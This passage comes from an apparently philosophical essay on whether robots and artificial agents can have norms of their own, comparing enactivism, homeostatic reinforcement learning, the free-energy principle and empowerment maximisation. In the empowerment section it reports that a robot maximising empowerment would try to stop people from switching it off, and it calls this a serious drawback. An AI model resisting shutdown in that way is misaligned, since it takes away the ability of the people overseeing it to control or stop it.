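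Homeostatic reinforcement learning combines the last two rows by taking a set point from control theory and adding the ability to judge an action by its later effects. The scrap robot can accept a rise in drive on the ramp because docking will lower it, whereas a thermostat responds only to the present error. This improves how the robot evaluates its actions, but its owner still supplies the criteria.

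Rafiee and Sutton also consider rewards for curiosity and methods that let agents construct goals from experience. They think these reduce the designer's control over the criteria, but that no existing method produces norms from the agent's own organisation. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates. An agent can easily maintain one of these without the others. The scrap robot maintains its battery and Man and colleagues' classifier maintains its ability to learn, but neither protects its hardware.

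### A reward from inside the body

Yoshida and colleagues reply that a homeostatic agent needs no source of reward outside its own body. The best version of this reply compares the agent with an animal. The parts of a mouse's brain that learn from reward don't determine what counts as hunger. They receive signals from the rest of the body, much as the scrap robot's learning algorithm receives readings from the battery. If a mouse's goals are its own even though its learning circuits didn't set them, it seems unfair to deny that the robot's goals are its own just because its learning algorithm didn't set them.

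This is a good answer to the objection that a learner must invent its own reward, but it doesn't explain what makes the body's signal worth obeying. Under the shaping result, if death is left out, a robot rewarded for reducing its drive has the same best policy as one its designer penalizes for missing its set points. Putting the calculation inside the robot doesn't change what is calculated. Similarly, moving a thermostat's dial from the hall into the boiler wouldn't make the chosen temperature the boiler's own. The comparison with the mouse supports the case for the robot only if the robot's body, like the mouse's, needs what the signal leads it to get.

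### Evolution as a designer

The mouse's set points came from evolution, so an outside origin can't by itself disqualify a norm. Critics who appeal to history must also count training as a history. Some philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, hold that a trait's function is the effect that led selection to preserve it. On that view, the forager's policy may well have the function of keeping its nutrients in range, since the training algorithm kept the changes that did so. But a policy trained to spin on the spot would then have the function of spinning. An appeal to history therefore either excludes the mouse or includes almost any trained machine.

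Organisational theorists avoid this problem by looking at what a system depends on now. On their account, a component has a function if its activity helps maintain the organisation that makes that activity possible (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026, *A Matter of Time*). A heart, for example, pumps the blood that keeps the body's tissues alive, including the heart muscle itself. By contrast, a hammer's function comes from the person who uses it, because driving nails doesn't help keep the hammer in existence.

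Froese and Ziemke agree that a system's origin does not matter. They identify a living system by what kind of system it is, rather than by how it behaves or where it came from. If chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would have as much at stake as a natural bacterium with the same structure, even though the chemists had chosen every part.

This is hard to reconcile with another of their demands, that the designer have no direct influence on the agent. They say this demand appears to rule out both explicit design and artificial evolution, and they want engineers to design environments in which agents form by themselves. That may be sound practical advice, since it is difficult to assemble by hand a system whose parts have to produce one another, but as a principle the demand would disqualify the chemists' bacterium.

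The complaint that the norms come from the designer is therefore slightly misleading. The designer's choice of 40°C matters mainly because the owner can change the number without changing anything else about the robot. If the robot needed to stay near 40°C the way a mouse needs to maintain its body temperature, it would hardly matter who had built it that way.

### A robot that powers its own controller

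The scrap robot seems to show some present dependence. Suppose one battery powers both its motors and the computer that runs its policy. The policy steers the robot to the dock, docking charges the battery, and the battery keeps the computer running. If the battery runs out, the policy stops controlling anything. This dependence is physical, so changing a label or a set point would not remove it.

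Froese and Ziemke respond to cases like this by saying that a robot without power "simply rests its operations until someone recharges it". Only the robot's activity depends on docking, because its parts and policy survive a flat battery. They add that engineers want machines that don't fall apart when the battery runs out.

The contrast with living things is less clear than they suggest when they write that a living being that ceases its operations also ceases to be a living being. Some tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, then revive years later in water. Fertility clinics keep human embryos frozen for years. So being able to stop and restart doesn't prove that a system has nothing at stake.

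The scrap robot still differs from most organisms, for which stopping is disastrous. It can stop at any moment, without preparation, and lose almost nothing except time. A mouse whose heart stops suffers irreversible damage within minutes. Even a tardigrade, which can survive drying, has to prepare for it, and drying too suddenly can kill it.

EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest unrefined organic matter in fuel cells, is a harder case. Froese and Ziemke imagine a version that gathers enough food to keep itself foraging. Its foraging and its microbes would then depend on each other, and new food would not revive microbes that had starved. Froese and Ziemke consider this robot slightly more precarious than one that recharges from a socket, but they still regard its need for a stable energy level as imposed from outside. They agree with its builders that it is a symbiosis between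 microbes and a machine. On that view, the microbes have something to lose, and the robot is the vehicle that feeds them.

A conventional robot could come closer with one small change. Suppose the scrap robot's policy is stored only in its main memory, with no copy elsewhere. This kind of memory usually stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so it needs power to rewrite every bit many times a second. The policy would be lost if the battery ran out, and the battery stays charged only because the policy steers the robot to the dock. Recharging the robot after the battery ran out would produce a working machine with no policy. A chess program in the same memory would also be lost without power, but its moves do nothing to keep the power on.

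This robot's policy helps to maintain itself, and its builders achieved this just by leaving out the backup. Having no backup is also part of what makes an animal's death serious, so the ease of this step is a weaker objection than how little the loop contains. The policy keeps the battery charged and the charge keeps the policy in memory, but the motors, wheels and memory chip would outlast both. In a cell, by contrast, nearly every part depends on the rest.

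### How much of itself a system must make

Enactive theorists disagree about how large such a loop has to be. Jonas set a strict standard, since he held that all intrinsic value comes from metabolism. By that standard, no robot made of durable parts has anything at stake, however well it regulates itself.

Froese and Ziemke treat metabolism as one case of a more general kind of organisation. They draw on the biologist Francisco Varela, who defined this organisation to cover autonomous systems "living or otherwise" and applied it to immune systems, nervous systems and societies. They also require only that a system generate its identity "at some level of description", because something that doesn't look autonomous under one description may be autonomous under another.

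Permissive enactivists think a robot could have norms of its own without physically producing itself. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) note that engineers have found it difficult to build machines that do physically produce themselves. They favour Di Paolo's alternative of building robots whose patterns of behaviour sustain themselves, as in the habit models. Situations would then be good or bad for such a robot depending on whether they helped sustain its habits. Norms would no longer be closely tied to survival, as Kiverstein and colleagues recognise when they mention smoking, a habit that can persist while harming the smoker.

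It is unclear whether the permissive view extends to simulations. A programmer could write a simulated cell whose metabolism rebuilds its membrane and whose membrane holds its metabolism together. According to Froese and Ziemke, enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous. One reason to doubt it is that the simulated membrane decays only because a line of code makes it decay. The records in the habit medium also decay only because of code, whereas the charge in a memory chip leaks away without any instruction. But someone who accepts the simulated cell could presumably also accept a forager whose joints wasted away without food, even if a line of code caused the wasting.

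### Why lasting is not enough

Permissive accounts of agency need a limit, or they will include things that plainly have no goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson criticise theories that treat robust self-stabilisation as sufficient for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurring ways. If anything with a state that an observer could call "preferred" is an agent, the word no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates from functions that people assign to it.

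The flame is an especially awkward example because it helps to maintain itself. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it usually recovers its shape after a draught. It is also more precarious than the scrap robot, since a flame that stops burning no longer exists. Yet few people would say that blowing out a candle is bad for the flame. Precariousness therefore can't be enough for having something at stake, which is one reason Froese and Ziemke also require adaptivity. The flame lacks this because it doesn't detect or respond to its wax running low.

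López-Díaz and Gershenson go further and separate four conditions:

- *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the structures that channel its own processes, such as enzymes and membranes, while matter flows through it.
- *Goal-directedness* means that its activity tends to keep it viable.
- *Agency* means that it anticipates possible futures and changes its dealings with the environment accordingly.
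- *Open-endedness* means that it can remake the variables and norms that define what being viable will mean for it.

They stress that autonomy is a process that happens over time. A cell's structures wear out at different rates, and the cell has to replace each one before it fails, so a snapshot cannot show whether a system maintains itself.

The scrap robot would satisfy only part of this scheme. It anticipates, since it climbs the ramp to gain charge later, and its activity tends to keep it running. But it does not replace any of its parts, and it cannot add or drop a regulated variable. López-Díaz and Gershenson start their account of agency from systems that already regenerate themselves, so the robot would probably not count as an agent in their main sense.

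López-Díaz and Gershenson also criticise theories at the other extreme, which treat agency as a basic property of living things without specifying what organisation a system needs to have it or what finding would show that a system lacks it. They intend their own scheme to apply to artificial systems as well, and they don't use the difference between internal and external purposes to separate every organism from every possible machine.

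### The right regulation

Functionalists think that how a system regulates itself matters more than whether it makes its own parts. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, whose view Froese and Ziemke discuss, propose that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions so as to satisfy a "viability constraint". Their example is a robot on a table that must keep moving without falling off the edge. It counts as cognitive as long as it does this, although it produces none of its own parts.

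Froese and Ziemke reply by adding another constraint, that the robot must stay on one side of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though crossing made no difference to it. The constraint exists only for the experimenter, and a set point that the owner can edit has the same problem.

The reply works against a definition that allows any constraint, but a functionalist can adopt a narrower one, in which a constraint counts only if violating it damages the system's ability to keep regulating itself. Falling off the table still counts as a violation because it may break the robot, and so does a flat battery. Crossing the middle of the table no longer counts because it does nothing to the robot, and the exact figure of 40°C no longer matters either. The narrower definition is close to what Yoshida and Man call vulnerability, and it captures much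 of what people worry about when they say that a robot could come to harm.

A functionalist can also ask why having something at stake would require a system to make its own parts. A person with a pacemaker depends on a part that a factory made and a surgeon installed, but has no less at stake than anyone else. Enactivists can answer that the rest of the person's body still produces itself. That seems true, but in giving this answer they concede that a self-maintaining system can include parts it didn't make, so the remaining dispute is about how many of its parts it must make.

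### Free energy and expected states

Another approach is to try to derive an agent's goals from the fact that it continues to exist. According to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things stay within the limited range of states typical for their kind. A state outside that range, such as a fish being on a riverbank, is "surprising" in the technical sense that it is improbable for such a creature. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce free energy, a related quantity that is never lower than the surprise.

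An organism's own nature determines which states are typical, so this looks like a way to get norms without a designer. But in an artificial agent, somebody usually writes down the probabilities, and that person is still choosing the target, even if it is expressed as an expectation. The agents in the food-sharing task sought high energy only because Yoshida and Man had given it the higher preferred probability. If they had swapped the two probabilities, the same formula would have made low energy the goal.

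The principle also applies very widely. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other's swing and can synchronize. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that one can describe each pendulum as inferring the motion of the other and so reducing free energy. They call this "mere" active inference and contrast it with the "adaptive" kind, in which a system chooses between courses of action by comparing how well each is likely to satisfy its preferences and how much it would learn from each.

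Kiverstein and colleagues use the example of a bacterium, simulated by Tschantz and colleagues, that runs towards food and tumbles to change direction. It tumbles when it estimates that it has less to gain from running, and runs again once it has less to learn from tumbling. Kiverstein and colleagues interpret falling free energy as a sign that the agent is faring well, much as homeostatic learning rewards a fall in drive. They present the simulation as a model of self-sustaining behaviour, not of a cell that produces itself.

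The philosopher Kathryn Nave has argued that this framework can't explain what makes something a self-producing system. Free-energy models use a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Organisms constantly replace their material and remake their own boundaries. Nave objects that a modeller has to know how an organism is organised before deciding where its blanket lies, so the blanket can't explain that organisation. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite Nave's 2025 work for the related point that the formalism doesn't by itself identify which systems produce their own boundaries. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms can all fit the same kind of statistical description.

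Kiverstein and colleagues, replying to Nave's earlier work, suggest giving each process in an organism its own Markov blanket. The outputs of one process would keep another within its expected states, and together the processes would keep the whole system going. This might describe a cell quite well, but their argument is informal, and they say the formal models have yet to be built. Even a successful model would show only that the mathematics can represent self-production, which is less than Nave asks for. They also say that the free-energy principle needs enactive cognitive science to solve the problem of meaning, so it can't settle the enactivists' dispute with robot builders on its own.

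### Keeping options open

If the trouble with a set point is that someone chose it, one could try to do without set points. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose that an agent should maximize its *empowerment*, which measures how much its actions could affect what it later senses. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in a given state is

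E = max I(S′; A)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that each carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When every action has a certain outcome, this is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart.

Suppose the scrap robot can drive north, south, east or west. In the middle of the yard, the four moves lead to four different views, so the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are only three different views and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. With a flat battery, every command has the same result and the robot's empowerment is zero. A robot that maximized empowerment would have a reason to avoid corners and flat batteries, although nobody had given it a target for either.

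Empowerment also covers failures that a drive function can miss. If a well-charged scrap robot rolls into the crusher, its drive function shows no loss, but the robot loses all its empowerment. Guckelsberger and Salge similarly point out that switching a robot off can leave its energy level high but always removes its control. They add that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. This is more like self-preservation than regulating a battery, and it would be a serious drawback in a machine that people need to control.

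Their boldest claim is that such a robot would produce and maintain itself in the enactive sense, because maintaining empowerment means preserving the ability to maintain it. This goes too far, because the robot preserves its options without making or repairing any of its parts, and if someone switches it off and on again, its empowerment returns in full. Guckelsberger and Salge reply that an abandoned robot eventually decays beyond recovery, but this is also true of a bicycle, which doesn't produce or maintain itself. They acknowledge that maximizing empowerment doesn't create a precarious existence, and that they have assumed a boundary between agent and world without showing that the agent maintains one.

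The designer still has to decide what the robot can sense and do, how many steps ahead it looks, and that more empowerment is better than less. These choices can go badly wrong. Suppose the yard contains a control panel with 64 buttons, each lighting a different lamp. Standing next to it would give the robot at least 6 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 in the open yard. If the robot looked only one step ahead, it would stay at the panel until its battery ran out.

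Empowerment still improves on a list of hand-picked targets in that it is a single measure that applies to many different bodies, and it often favours staying functional. Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that empowerment could give an agent a genuine concern for its surroundings if the agent already has a precarious existence and if Froese and Ziemke are right about what that implies. Empowerment can't give an agent something at stake, though it could identify what an agent that already has something at stake should protect.

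### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are empirical. Engineers can find out what a robot loses when its battery goes flat, and whether a machine that rebuilds its own regulating mechanism copes better with damage. They can also test whether robots that maximize empowerment keep themselves charged in places nobody designed for the purpose.

Other arguments are partly mathematical. Aguilera and colleagues, whose work Kiverstein and colleagues discuss, found that in simple linear systems the assumptions behind the free-energy principle allow only symmetrical interactions between a system and its environment. An adaptive agent needs an asymmetrical interaction, in which it adjusts how the environment affects it. Kiverstein and colleagues respond that the models are idealisations, and that real systems can break the assumptions for a while and still fit them on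 average. A worked model of an adaptive agent would do more to settle this than further argument.

One enactivist prediction has fared badly. Froese and Ziemke expected self-generated identity to help machines with a classic AI problem, picking out what is relevant as circumstances change. Large language models now do this across a very wide range of tasks without having to keep themselves in existence. Rafiee and Sutton describe these models as imitating patterns in human-produced data, so an enactivist could say that the models borrow their sense of relevance from us. That may be right, but it is a claim about whose sense of relevance the models use and no longer a prediction about what machines without self-maintenance can do.

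The remaining disagreement is about what the word "norm" should mean. People could agree about which parts of the scrap robot decay, what recharging restores and who chose the memory chip, and still disagree about whether running out of charge is a failure for the robot itself. The table shows how three of the positions would probably judge the same cases.

| Position | What a norm requires | Robot with its policy saved | Robot whose policy vanishes when flat | Candle flame |
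|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enactivism | A system that makes its own parts and regulates itself | No norm of its own | No norm of its own | No norm of its own |
| Permissive enactivism | Some set of processes that sustain one another and regulate themselves | Probably no norm of its own | Possibly a norm for the policy | No norm of its own |
| Functionalism, narrow version | Regulation that protects the ability to regulate | Running flat is a failure | Running flat is a failure | No norm of its own |

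More measurements would not change these verdicts, but the choice between them isn't arbitrary. A definition under which the candle flame has a norm would be too broad for most people, and one under which a frozen embryo has no stake because its metabolism has stopped would seem too narrow to many. The robot whose policy vanishes is harder to use as a test because people don't have firm opinions about it.
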